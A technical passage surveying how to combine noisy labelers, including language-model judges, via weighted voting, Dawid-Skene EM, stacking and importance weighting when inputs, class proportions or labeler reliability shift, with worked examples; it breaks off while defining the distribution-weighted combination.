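# Combining noisy or miscalibrated labelers when inputs or class proportions change

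## Labelers, voting rules and kinds of shift

Label aggregation means combining several imperfect judgements about the same item into one label. The judgements come from *labelers*, which may be crowd workers, hand-written rules, trained classifiers, or language models prompted to act as judges. An *aggregator* is the rule that turns the labelers' outputs on an item into a single label or probability. Majority voting is the simplest aggregator. Most of the better ones are learned, meaning their weights are fitted to past data. Psychometricians have used probabilistic models of disagreeing raters since the 1950s, and epidemiologists since the 1970s.

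An aggregator's weights reflect the past data used to fit them. Statisticians call the distribution that data came from the *source* and the distribution the aggregator is then used on the *target*, and the two often differ.

*CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small language model for labeling content, describes how content moderation platforms began with keyword filters and with matching files against known bad ones, then added classifiers whose scores send a post either to automatic action or to a human reviewer. It also notes that two classifiers of comparable accuracy can disagree about the same post, which is one reason to use more than one. Suppose a platform combines a keyword rule, a language model and a contract reviewer, and still uses weights that its engineers fitted last year on a few thousand posts with known answers. Since then, a new community has arrived with its own slang, a spam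 wave has tripled the share of bad posts, the vendor has updated the language model, and the policy team has rewritten the rules, so some posts that were allowed last year are now violations. Policy rewrites are common enough that *Case as Judge* (2026) built a test set around them of 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which get a different label when the policy changes.

### From error rates to votes

In a yes-or-no task, a post either violates policy ($y=+1$) or does not ($y=-1$), and labeler $i$ gives an answer $a_i$, also $+1$ or $-1$. The labeler's *accuracy* $p_i$ is the probability that $a_i=y$. Accuracy combines two kinds of error that can occur at very different rates. For example, a keyword rule may miss half of all violations yet almost never flag an innocent post. The *confusion matrix* separates these errors by giving the probability of each possible answer for each true class. But Li and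 Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, point out that with $L$ classes a full confusion matrix has $L(L-1)$ free parameters per labeler, compared with one for accuracy, and often overfits small datasets.

Another assumption, and the most important, is that labelers are *conditionally independent*. This means that once the true label is fixed, an error by one labeler gives no information about errors by the others.

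The best voting rule now follows from Bayes' rule. Let $\pi$ be the share of violations. The odds that a post is a violation, given all the answers, equal the prior odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$ times the ratio of how probable those answers are under each class. Conditional independence lets this ratio split into one factor per labeler. If a labeler is right with probability $p_i$ in both classes, its "yes" is $p_i/(1-p_i)$ times as probable for a violation as for an innocent post, and its "no" contributes the inverse. Taking logarithms gives

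$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid a)}{P(y=-1\mid a)}=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_i a_i\,\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

With equal class proportions, the first term is zero, and the most probable label is the sign of a weighted vote with weights $w_i=\ln(p_i/(1-p_i))$, the *log-odds weights*. This vote is optimal because no rule that uses only the answers can be more accurate than picking the most probable label. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) published the result for committees in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. A labeler that is right half the time gets weight zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote.

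Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, proved that the error of such a panel is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where $\Phi=\sum_i(p_i-\tfrac12)w_i$. By this bound, the vote of fifty independent labelers of accuracy 0.7 would be wrong less than 1.5% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich also remark that of the two assumptions, independence and equal classes, only independence is restrictive, because anyone can estimate the class proportions from data. This holds as long as the data come from the distribution on which the vote will run, so under shift the assumption of equal classes becomes a problem too.

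When errors differ by class or there are more than two classes, the same argument works with whole confusion matrices. The rule, as Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, write it, is to choose the class $c$ with the largest value of

$$\ln\pi_c+\sum_i\ln P(a_i\mid y=c).$$

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which this rule overturns a majority vote. Category 1 makes up 20% of items. Two annotators label an item 1, and a third labels it 2. The first two mislabel category-2 items as 1 40% and 30% of the time, while the third rarely mislabels items from either category. The resulting probability that the item belongs to category 1 is 0.11.

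### How a small change flips the rule

If three labelers have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the classes are equally common and errors are independent, the optimal rule gives the labelers weights of 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker labelers together outweigh the first by 1.69 to 1.39, so the optimal rule is the same as majority voting, and it is right 82.6% of the time. If the first labeler's accuracy rises to 0.9, its weight becomes 2.20, which is more than the other two combined, so the optimal rule always follows the first labeler.

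The switch happens at an accuracy of about 0.845. Estimates of 0.84 and 0.85 therefore lead to different rules, which give different labels on about 15% of items. Both rules are equally accurate at the switching point, but accuracy can suffer when a labeler's reliability changes and the weights aren't updated. If the first labeler's accuracy was 0.9 during fitting and has since fallen to 0.7, the aggregator still always follows that labeler and is right 70% of the time. A plain majority of three labelers, each with accuracy 0.7, would be right 78.4% of the time.

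Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) worked out the general pattern in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*. If the true accuracies stay fixed and one estimate varies, the vote's accuracy changes in steps, with the highest step around the true value. Modest errors therefore often don't reduce the vote's accuracy. They warn that even a tiny error is harmful when the true value lies at the edge of a step, but this seems too pessimistic, since the vote's accuracy does not drop at that edge, just as it does not at 0.845 above. In their numerical examples, overestimating a labeler's accuracy reduced the vote's accuracy more than underestimating it did.

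They also proved that when the estimates are right on average, the accuracy that the operator computes from them equals, in expectation, the accuracy that the vote achieves. This no longer holds under shift, because a labeler that has got worse since the fitting is overestimated on every item, so the errors don't average out. In the example above, the operator expects 90% accuracy but gets 70%.

Small samples cause problems even without a shift. A labeler that got all ten of its test items right has an estimated accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. For such cases, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the bounded weight $\hat p_i-\tfrac12$, which is safe with very little data but cannot make full use of a single excellent labeler.

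### Fitting the weights without true labels

So far we have assumed that the labelers' accuracies are known or that their errors can be counted against an answer key, but often there is no key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) considers this problem in patient records, where several doctors take a history from the same patient and nobody knows the true answer.

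In the Dawid-Skene model, each item has a hidden true class, and the class proportions are fixed. Each labeler answers according to its own confusion matrix, which is the same for every item. Given the true class, the labelers' errors are independent. Neither the true classes nor the error rates are known, so the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm estimates them in turn. It uses Bayes' rule to infer each item's class probabilities from the current error rates and class proportions, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the rates and proportions, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

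1. Start with a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote. Write $q_{jc}$ for the current probability that item $j$ belongs to class $c$.
2. In the M-step, treat these probabilities as if they were the truth and count. The share of class $c$ is the average of $q_{jc}$ over all items. The probability that labeler $i$ answers $k$ on class $c$ is the sum of $q_{jc}$ over the items where it answered $k$, divided by the sum of $q_{jc}$ over all the items it labeled.
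3. In the E-step, recompute each $q_{jc}$ by Bayes' rule: multiply the share of class $c$ by the probabilities, under class $c$, of the answers that item $j$ received, then rescale so that the classes sum to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) rounds every $q_{jc}$ to 0 or 1 after each E-step, which speeds up convergence.

The three labelers from before, whose true accuracies are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, illustrate the loop. With unlimited unlabeled items, equal classes and one accuracy per labeler, scoring them against the majority vote gives estimates of 0.83, 0.79 and 0.79. These are too high because each labeler's own vote counts toward the majority. The E-step then gives the majority only a 74% chance of being right on items where the first labeler disagrees with the other two. The next M-step lowers the estimates to 0.80, 0.74 and 0.74, and later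 rounds gradually approach the true values, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

This works without any true labels because the labelers' rates of agreement carry information about their accuracies. In the example, the first labeler agrees with each of the others on 62% of items, while those two agree with each other on 58%. If errors are independent, only one set of better-than-chance accuracies produces this pattern. Accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 produce the same pattern, so choosing between the two sets requires an assumption from outside the data. *SkillAggregation* (2024), which applies the method to verdicts of language-model judges, starts every judge's accuracy between 0.5 and 1. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the set that matches the majority votes.

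EM raises the likelihood at every round but can stop at a local optimum. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, compute the starting point from the labelers' joint answer frequencies and prove that the result is then close to the best achievable rate under the model. The model itself is another weak point, because if several labelers share a blind spot, their agreement there looks like accuracy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine language-model judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and that neither Dawid-Skene nor accuracy-weighted voting did much to reduce this shortfall.

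### Fitting the weights with true labels

The alternative, called stacking, is to collect correct answers for some items and train a model that takes the labelers' outputs as inputs. This model may be a logistic regression, a set of decision trees or a small neural network.

Logistic regression is the method most similar to the log-odds vote. Under the assumptions of the derivation above, its coefficients converge to the log-odds weights and its constant term to $\ln(\pi/(1-\pi))$. It is more flexible than the log-odds vote when those assumptions fail. For example, if two labelers always give the same answer, the log-odds vote counts the same evidence twice, while the regression splits one weight between them.

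Recent systems let the weights depend on the item. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) marks a language-model judge's score as good when it is close enough to a human expert's score, then trains decision trees to predict which judges' scores will be good for each item. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) learns the function that combines the judges' scores. Its training targets, which it treats as ground truth, come from language models that simulate human annotators.

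The choice between the two approaches matters a great deal once the data shift. An aggregator fitted to true labels can learn which errors go together, but refitting it to the target requires new true labels from the target, which are slow and expensive to collect. Dawid-Skene can be refitted on that morning's unlabeled posts, but this relies on agreement among labelers still indicating the true label in the way the model assumes.

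### Three kinds of shift

Write $x$ for the item itself, $y$ for its true label, and $s$ and $t$ for source and target.

**Covariate shift** changes the distribution of inputs but not the probability of each label given an input, so $p_t(x)\neq p_s(x)$ but $p_t(y\mid x)=p_s(y\mid x)$. The new community with its own slang is an example, provided that a post's label under the policy doesn't depend on who wrote it.

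**Label shift** changes the class proportions, $p_t(y)\neq p_s(y)$, but not the distribution of inputs within each class, $p_t(x\mid y)=p_s(x\mid y)$. A spam wave is label shift if the new violations look just like the old ones and there are only more of them. Suppose category 1 in Passonneau and Carpenter's example grows from 20% to 80% of items. The correct decision then flips, because the same three answers from the same three annotators give category 1 a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.11.

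**Reliability drift** is any change over time in how often a labeler is right. Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, define the accuracy of labeler $i$ at time $t$ in a way that, with their extensions, reads

$$p_i(t)=P_{x\sim D_t}\big(\ell_{i,t}(x)=y_t(x)\big).$$

Drift has three separate causes, each marked by a subscript $t$ for time. The inputs $D_t$ can change. The labeler $\ell_{i,t}$ can change, as when a reviewer gets tired or a vendor updates a model. The right answer $y_t$ can also change, as when a platform rewrites its policy.

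These definitions overlap, as an example adapted from Mazzetto and colleagues shows. The task is to sort animal pictures into mammals and birds, and one labeler is a rule that outputs "bird" whenever it detects wings. In the source, 2% of the mammals are bats, so the rule is right on 98% of mammals. In the target, 30% are bats, so it is right on 70%. The overall proportion of mammals to birds may be unchanged. This is covariate shift, because a bat is still a mammal. It is not label shift, because the mix of animals within a class has changed. It is also reliability drift by definition, because the rule's confusion matrix has changed, even though the rule itself has not.

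Label shift can produce a similar illusion by changing a classifier's overall accuracy while its confusion matrix stays the same. For example, a classifier might label 95% of innocent posts and 60% of violations correctly. When violations make up 10% of traffic, its overall accuracy is 91.5% and its log-odds weight is 2.38. When they make up 50%, its accuracy falls to 77.5% and its weight to 1.24.

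One cannot always tell the kind of shift from unlabeled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, construct a case in which the same labeled source data and the same target inputs fit both covariate shift and label shift, but the same classifier has a different error rate under each. For a simpler example with one feature, suppose violations make up half of the source posts, and a warning word appears in 80% of violations and 20% of innocent posts. In the target, the word appears in 68% of all posts. Violations have then risen to 80% of posts if this is label shift, but to about 61% if it is covariate shift.

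### What an aggregator relies on

Every rule in this section involves three quantities: the reliability of each labeler, the class proportions, and the dependence between the labelers' errors. The log-odds vote uses explicit numbers for reliability and assumes that the classes are equally common and the errors are independent. Dawid-Skene estimates reliability and class proportions but also assumes independent errors. A stacked model combines all three quantities in its coefficients, which makes them harder to inspect. Every kind of shift can change these quantities.

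| What changes | Labeler reliability | Class proportions | Dependence between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs (covariate shift) | Confusion matrices move if the mix inside a class moves | Often move as well | Grows if more items are hard for several labelers at once |
| Class proportions (label shift) | Confusion matrices stay fixed; overall accuracy moves if errors are uneven across classes | Move by definition | Fixed within each class; the correlation over all items can move |
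| The labeler itself (drift) | Moves | Stay fixed | Moves if several labelers change together, for example through a shared model update |
| The right answer (drift) | Falls for labelers that keep to the old definition | Move if the new policy is stricter or looser | Grows, because those labelers now fail on the same items |

The dependence column is the easiest to overlook. Suppose two labelers are each right on 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, whatever the class, with independent errors within each group. If the source holds only easy items, the labelers are conditionally independent there, and tests on source data should support this. If half of the target items are hard, each labeler is wrong on 25% of them overall. If their errors were still independent, both would be wrong on about 6% of target items, but the actual rate is about 10%.

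## Weights when the mix of inputs changes

A labeler's accuracy is an average over items, so it depends on which items arrive. If labeler $i$ is right on input $x$ with probability $p_i(x)$, its accuracy on a population with input distribution $p(x)$ is

$$p_i=\int p_i(x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

Covariate shift changes $p(x)$, and a labeler's accuracy changes with it, as happened to the wing-detecting rule when the inputs included more bats. A score such as "87% accurate" measures a labeler on a particular collection of items, so a voting weight computed from it is only right for similar collections.

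Suppose the content platform's keyword rule, contract reviewer and language model screen both short and long messages. The keyword rule does well on short messages, but stray words cause it to make errors on long ones. The language model needs context, so it does better on long messages. Within each type, half the messages are violations, each labeler errs equally often on violations and non-violations, and the labelers' errors are independent. Short messages make up 90% of the source data and 10% of the target data.

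| Labeler | Accuracy on short | Accuracy on long | Source average | Source log-odds weight | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| Reviewer | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.71 |
| Language model | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

With the source weights, the keyword rule outweighs the other two labelers combined, so it decides every message alone. Its accuracy falls from 0.87 on the source to 0.63 on the target. Here is how that compares with other rules:

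| Voting rule | Accuracy on source | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights from source averages | 0.870 | 0.630 |
| Majority vote | 0.872 | 0.838 |
| Log-odds weights from target averages | 0.630 | 0.870 |
| Separate log-odds weights for short and long messages | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Majority voting is slightly better than the source weights even on the source, because pooling the two types of message breaks independence, as it did with the easy and hard items earlier. The keyword rule and the language model are wrong together on 4.0% of source messages, whereas independence would imply 4.8%. If 88% of source messages had been short instead of 90%, the same formula would have produced a majority vote, and the operator would have lost far less on the target.

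### Reweighting the source data

The standard correction is importance weighting, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed for covariate shift in 2000. It counts each labeled source item $w(x)=p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ times. Since the probability of each label given the input stays the same, $p_t(x,y)=w(x)\,p_s(x,y)$, and for any quantity $g$ that depends on an item and its label,

$$E_t[g(x,y)]=E_s[w(x)\,g(x,y)].$$

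In the example, each short message counts $0.1/0.9=1/9$ times and each long one $0.9/0.1=9$ times. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labeled source messages are short. The language model is right on about 540 of the short ones and 90 of the long ones, so its reweighted accuracy is $(540/9+90\times 9)/1000=0.87$, which is its true accuracy on the target. The same calculation gives 0.63 for the keyword rule and 0.71 for the reviewer. With weights based on these accuracies, the language model's label always determines the combined label, and accuracy on the target rises from 0.63 to 0.87 without using any target labels.

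Reweighting increases variance, because 100 long messages now carry 90% of the total weight. The 1,000 reweighted labels are about as informative as 123 labels drawn directly from the target, according to the common approximation $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. If only 1% of source messages were long, that number would be about 12.

Reweighting helps here only because the aggregator applies the same weights to every message. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, summarise Shimodaira's result that, for models with a fixed number of parameters, reweighting matters when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true relationship. If someone fits a straight line to a curve, the best line depends on where the inputs lie. Given enough data, a model that can represent the curve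 will fit it whether trained on the old or the new mix of inputs, so reweighting is unnecessary.

A single set of voting weights has the same limitation as the straight line, because no one set is best for both short and long messages. Separate weights for each message type are best for both, and an operator can fit them on the source without reweighting. A more flexible model doesn't always remove the problem, though. Kernel ridge regression can fit a wide range of curves, but Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that if the truth lies outside that range, the fit converges to a different approximation depending on how one weights the data.

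### Importance-weighted aggregation

The reweighted log-odds vote still assumes independent errors. Dinu, Holzleitner and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation*, avoid this assumption. They look for the fixed coefficients $c_i$ that minimise the squared error of $\sum_i c_i f_i(x)$ on the target, where $f_i(x)$ is the output of labeler $i$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one linear equation per labeler:

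$$\sum_j c_j\,E_t[f_i(x)f_j(x)]=E_t[y\,f_i(x)].$$

The left side contains no true labels, so unlabeled target items are enough to estimate it. The right side does contain them, and importance weighting replaces it with $E_s[w(x)\,y\,f_i(x)]$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate $w(x)$ from unlabeled source and target inputs.
2. Run the labelers on $m$ unlabeled target items. For each pair of labelers, average the product of their outputs. These averages form a matrix $G$.
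3. Run the labelers on $n$ labeled source items. For each labeler, average the product of the importance weight, the true label and the labeler's output. These averages form a vector $g$.
4. Solve $Gc=g$ for the coefficients $c$.

For the three labelers of the example, with answers coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the system is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.12&0.16\\0.12&1&0.30\\0.16&0.30&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}c_1\\c_2\\c_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.26\\0.42\\0.74\end{pmatrix}.$$

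The solution is 0.13 for the keyword rule, 0.21 for the reviewer and 0.66 for the language model, so the combined label again always matches the language model's and scores 0.87. An ordinary regression on source labels gives 0.59, 0.30 and 0.12, in the same order, so the combined label always matches the keyword rule's. Because the matrix $G$ comes from the target, the coefficients adjust without any target labels if two labelers start to agree more often there, for whatever reason.

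Dinu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the result $\tilde f$. Write $R_t$ for mean squared error on the target, $f_t$ for the best possible predictor and $f^*$ for the best fixed linear combination of the labelers. For large enough samples, with probability $1-\delta$,

$$R_t(\tilde f)-R_t(f_t)\le 2\big[R_t(f^*)-R_t(f_t)\big]+C\ln\tfrac1\delta\Big(\tfrac1n+\tfrac1m\Big).$$

The avoidable error is at most about twice that of the best linear combination. The bound is probably loose by this factor of two, because with the correct importance weights, $G$ and $g$ converge to their true values and the coefficients converge to the best ones. It matters more that the theorem leaves out the error from estimating $w(x)$ and compares against the best *fixed* combination. In the example, that combination gets 0.87, while weights that depend on message type get 0.90.

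For their experiments they trained 16,680 models with 11 domain-adaptation algorithms, which are methods for training on one population and predicting on another. Each panel of labelers consisted of models from one algorithm with different settings. The tasks included classifying product reviews across product categories (Amazon Reviews), sleep stages from brain recordings (Sleep-EDF), and physical activities from phone and watch sensors (UCI-HAR, HHAR and WISDM). These are the average accuracies on the target:

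| Dataset | Majority vote | Regression on source labels | Importance-weighted aggregation | One model, chosen by importance-weighted validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Reviews | 0.787 | 0.789 | 0.788 | 0.772 |
| Sleep-EDF | 0.729 | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.700 |
| UCI-HAR | 0.840 | 0.769 | 0.835 | 0.774 |
| HHAR | 0.771 | 0.722 | 0.787 | 0.746 |
| WISDM | 0.768 | 0.737 | 0.764 | 0.736 |

Importance-weighted aggregation beat regression on source labels by 2 to 7 percentage points on the four sensor datasets, so source-fitted weights hurt performance there and the method corrected this. It did much less well against majority voting, gaining 0.1, 0.8 and 1.6 points on three datasets and losing 0.5 and 0.4 on the other two, with standard deviations of about 1 to 3 points. Majority voting needs neither labels nor importance weights. The tests may also have favored it, since the models in each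 panel came from the same algorithm. Dinu and colleagues report that their method tends to do better than the alternatives when a panel contains many inaccurate models.

### Correcting only part of the way

Since full reweighting is noisy, a weaker correction can be more accurate. One option is to raise each importance weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). In the example, $\lambda=\tfrac12$ turns the weights $1/9$ and $9$ into $1/3$ and $3$. The reweighted sample is half short and half long, and all three labelers have an accuracy of 0.75 on it. The log-odds rule therefore becomes a majority vote, which scores 0.838 on the target. That is less than the 0.87 from full correction, but the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones instead of 123.

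Earlier methods pick a single correction strength $\lambda$, for instance by cross-validation. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) instead fits a linear regression at each of several strengths, such as 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and combines the fits with non-negative weights that sum to one. The method averages over correction strengths, not labelers, but it could fit a stacked aggregator if the regression's inputs were the labelers' outputs.

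To choose the averaging weights $v$, they need an estimate of target error that uses no target labels. The fully reweighted fit $\hat f_{\text{full}}$ is approximately right on average, so the distance from it is a natural starting point. But minimising that distance alone would always select $\hat f_{\text{full}}$ itself, however noisy it was. They add a penalty, so the criterion is in effect

$$C(v)=\operatorname{mean}_t\big[(\hat f_v-\hat f_{\text{full}})^2\big]+\phi\;\operatorname{mean}_t\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\hat f_v,\hat f_{\text{full}})\big],$$

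where $\hat f_v$ is the averaged fit, the means are over target inputs, and the covariance comes from noise in the source labels. The covariance is usually high when $\hat f_v$ relies on the strongly reweighted fits and a few source items carry most of the weight, so the penalty steers the average away from extreme weights. Expanding the square shows why $\phi=2$ is the natural choice: if $\hat f_{\text{full}}$ is unbiased, $C(v)$ then equals the target error on average, up to a constant that does not depend on $v$. A larger value such as $\ln n$ pushes the average further toward the unweighted fit.

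The optimality result covers misspecified models. As the samples grow, the ratio of the method's avoidable target error to that of the best possible average of the same fits converges to 1. The proof requires that the importance weights have an upper limit and that their estimates improve quickly enough. When the linear model is correct, the unweighted fit is the best candidate, and the averaging weights concentrate on it or on fits very close to it if the penalty grows.

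Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on real data by predicting birth weight from US birth certificates, with 2016 as the source and 2024 as the target. They repeated the test 1,000 times at each sample size and recorded how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same run. The figures below are in hundredths of a squared kilogram, and the averaged fit uses $\phi=\ln n$.

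| Labeled source records | Averaged over strengths | No reweighting | Full reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Averaging did best at every sample size, although the differences were small in absolute terms. Full reweighting did worse than no reweighting at every size. The simulations suggest that this is because the unweighted fit had less variance, which helped when labels were few and outcomes noisy. Stronger corrections became competitive as the noise fell.

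### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting relies on three premises: that labels given inputs stay the same, that the source covers the target, and that one can estimate $w(x)$.

The first premise fails whenever the right answer changes, and reweighting can then do harm. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how much harm with a pair of cases. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every label is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The learner must choose a cutoff, labeling everything below it 1 and everything above it 0. A cutoff of 0.7 makes the fewest source errors and labels the entire target 0. Reweighting ignores source items below 0.9, which moves the cutoff to 1 and labels the entire target 1.

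Reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed. But if the right answer in the target has become 0, as might happen after a policy is rewritten, reweighting raises the error from zero to 100%. The labeled source data and unlabeled target data are identical in both cases, so you can't tell from them which case applies.

An aggregator also needs its labelers to keep answering the same way on a given input. If a vendor updates a language model used as a labeler, engineers can rerun the new version on stored source items and recompute the weights. Doing the same for reviewers whose habits have changed means paying them to label the old items again.

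The second premise is overlap. In another example from Ben-David and colleagues, reweighting fails without it even though covariate shift holds. The inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points form the source and all have label 0, while the even-numbered points form the target and all have label 1. No input occurs in both populations, so the condition that inputs keep their labels holds trivially. If the points are close together, the populations also give nearly identical results on any test that counts how many items fall in an interval. But every source label is 0, so under any reweighting, a cutoff fitted to the source wrongly assigns 0 to practically every target point.

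Importance weights don't exist here, because the target lies outside the source. Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving each missing point a tiny probability in the source would make the weights exist, but the problem would remain. If one source item in a million is even-numbered, a sample of 1,000 labels will almost never contain one.

They also prove a more general result for any learner that has labeled source data and only unlabeled target data. Any such learner can fail when covariate shift holds and the two input distributions are similar, in the sense of the interval test. It can also fail when covariate shift holds and some classifier in its class does well on both populations. In each case there are problems on which the learner has an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. Similar inputs and a classifier that does well on both populations are together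 enough for learning to succeed, even without covariate shift. An operator can check without labels whether the inputs are similar, but not whether such a classifier exists. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, note that measuring the corresponding term in the error bounds usually requires some target labels.

Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the total sample a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings where most of that sample can be unlabeled target items, which are cheap to collect.

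Labels that alternate from point to point are contrived, so these results bear more on guarantees than on what usually happens. A milder version could arise if two communities write messages of similar length with similar words, but one uses a certain word as an insult and the other uses it among friends. An estimate of $w(x)$ based on length and vocabulary would show almost no shift.

The third premise is that one can estimate $w(x)$. Dinu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal sample sizes, if the classifier gives an input probability $q$ of coming from the target, the importance weight is $q/(1-q)$. When $q$ is near 1, a small error in it changes the weight a lot. A $q$ of 0.95 gives a weight of 19, and 0.97 gives about 32. Estimating the weight from a simple feature such as length is much easier, but it works only if, among messages of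 the same length, labels and labeler errors follow the same pattern in both populations.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, deal with ratios that have no upper limit, which many earlier proofs exclude. For example, if source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density $-\ln x$, the ratio goes to infinity near zero. Their method first estimates the ratio of the target to a *mixture* of source and target,

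$$r(x)=\frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x)+1-\alpha},$$

which can never exceed $1/\alpha$. It then caps the estimate slightly below this limit and converts it back to $w(x)$. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, importance weights of 9, 90 and 900 become 1.80, 1.98 and 2.00, so the quantity to estimate is much better behaved. The cap is necessary because the conversion back magnifies errors near the limit.

They prove near-optimal learning rates when all moments of the ratio are finite and both the mixture ratio and the target function are smooth enough. Reaching these rates also requires unlabeled data. In the least smooth case they cover, the number of unlabeled items must grow roughly as the square of the number of labeled ones, so 1,000 labels would need about a million unlabeled items. The result is a good answer to the objection that importance weighting only works with bounded ratios, but it does not apply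 to the example with odd and even points because it still requires the source to cover every part of the target.

### Weights that depend on the input

The best rule in the opening example used no importance weights at all. It gave each labeler a weight that depends on the message,

$$w_i(x)=\ln\frac{p_i(x)}{1-p_i(x)},$$

and it scored 0.90 on both populations. If errors are independent at each input, this weight is correct under any mix of inputs, because covariate shift changes neither $p_i(x)$ nor the probability of a violation given $x$. When class proportions differ between types of message, the rule also needs a separate prior term for each type.

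$p_i(x)$ is hard to learn. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide inputs into regions and count the labeler's errors in each. With 100 labeled messages in a region, the estimate of an accuracy of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.03. With ten messages, the standard error is about 0.09, and a labeler of that accuracy has a 35% chance of making no errors and getting an infinite weight. Twenty regions with 100 labels each require 2,000 labels, and a random sample of that size will include fewer than 100 messages from the rare regions. Someone who expects the mix to change should therefore label more messages of the rare types than a random sample would include.

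The alternative is to assume some structure, so that labels from one region also help set the weights in others. For instance, if each labeler was trained on its own population, the weights can be computed from the densities of those populations. More commonly, one assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with features of the input. This reduces the number of labels needed where the source has data, but where it has none, the weights depend entirely on the assumption.

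Suppose the source contains messages of up to 60 words, and the keyword rule is right on 90% of those with 20 words and 80% of those with 60. A logistic model that is linear in length extends this trend and predicts 44% accuracy at 140 words. That is worse than chance, so the aggregator would reverse the keyword rule's vote on such messages, which would be a mistake if the rule's accuracy levels off at 60%. Decision trees, like the ones that *Who Judges the Judge?* trained to choose among language-model judges, would instead predict the same accuracy for all longer messages as for the longest ones in the source. This is less drastic but no better supported. The impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues apply to both methods, since neither has target labels.

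An operator can find where this extrapolation happens without any target labels, by counting the target items that fall in regions with few source labels. For those regions, the operator can buy some labels, estimate reliability from how often the labelers agree, or choose weights for the worst case. A plain majority vote may also be a reasonable fallback. In the opening example, it is right on 83% of long messages without needing any labeled ones, while the keyword rule that the source weights select is right on 60%.

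## Combining models trained on different populations

Input-dependent weights usually require labeled data from every region of the input space. They require far less when each labeler is a model trained on its own population, because we can infer from the populations where each model is reliable. Suppose several hospitals have each trained a model on their own patients. Privacy rules prevent them from pooling records, but they can share the models. A new clinic wants to combine these models, and its patient population is a mixture of the hospitals' populations in unknown proportions.

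*Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) analysed this problem. One of the motives came from speech recognition, where developers often keep the models for different groups of speakers but not the recordings, which take up far more space.

### Why a fixed average fails

The simplest approach is to average the models with fixed weights, but this can fail even when every model is perfect on its own population. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) prove this in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, using two populations that each contain a single input. Population A contains only input $a$, with true value 0, and model A always outputs 0. Population B contains only input $b$, with true value 1, and model B always outputs 1.

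A fixed average that gives model B a weight of $c$ outputs $c$ on both inputs. If the target is an even mixture, its squared error is

$$\tfrac12c^2+\tfrac12(1-c)^2=\tfrac14+\left(c-\tfrac12\right)^2\ge\tfrac14.$$

Weighting each model by how likely the input is under its population removes the error here. Input $a$ never occurs in population B, so model A gets all the weight on $a$, and model B gets all the weight on $b$. More training data would not help, since neither model makes any errors on its own population.

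### The distribution-weighted combination

Let $f_i(x)$ be the output of model $i$ and $D_i(x)$ the probability of input $x$ under its population. Mansour and colleagues define the *distribution-weighted combination* as

$$h_z(x)=\sum_i\frac{z_iD_i(x)}{\sum_j z_jD_j(x)}\,f_i(x),$$

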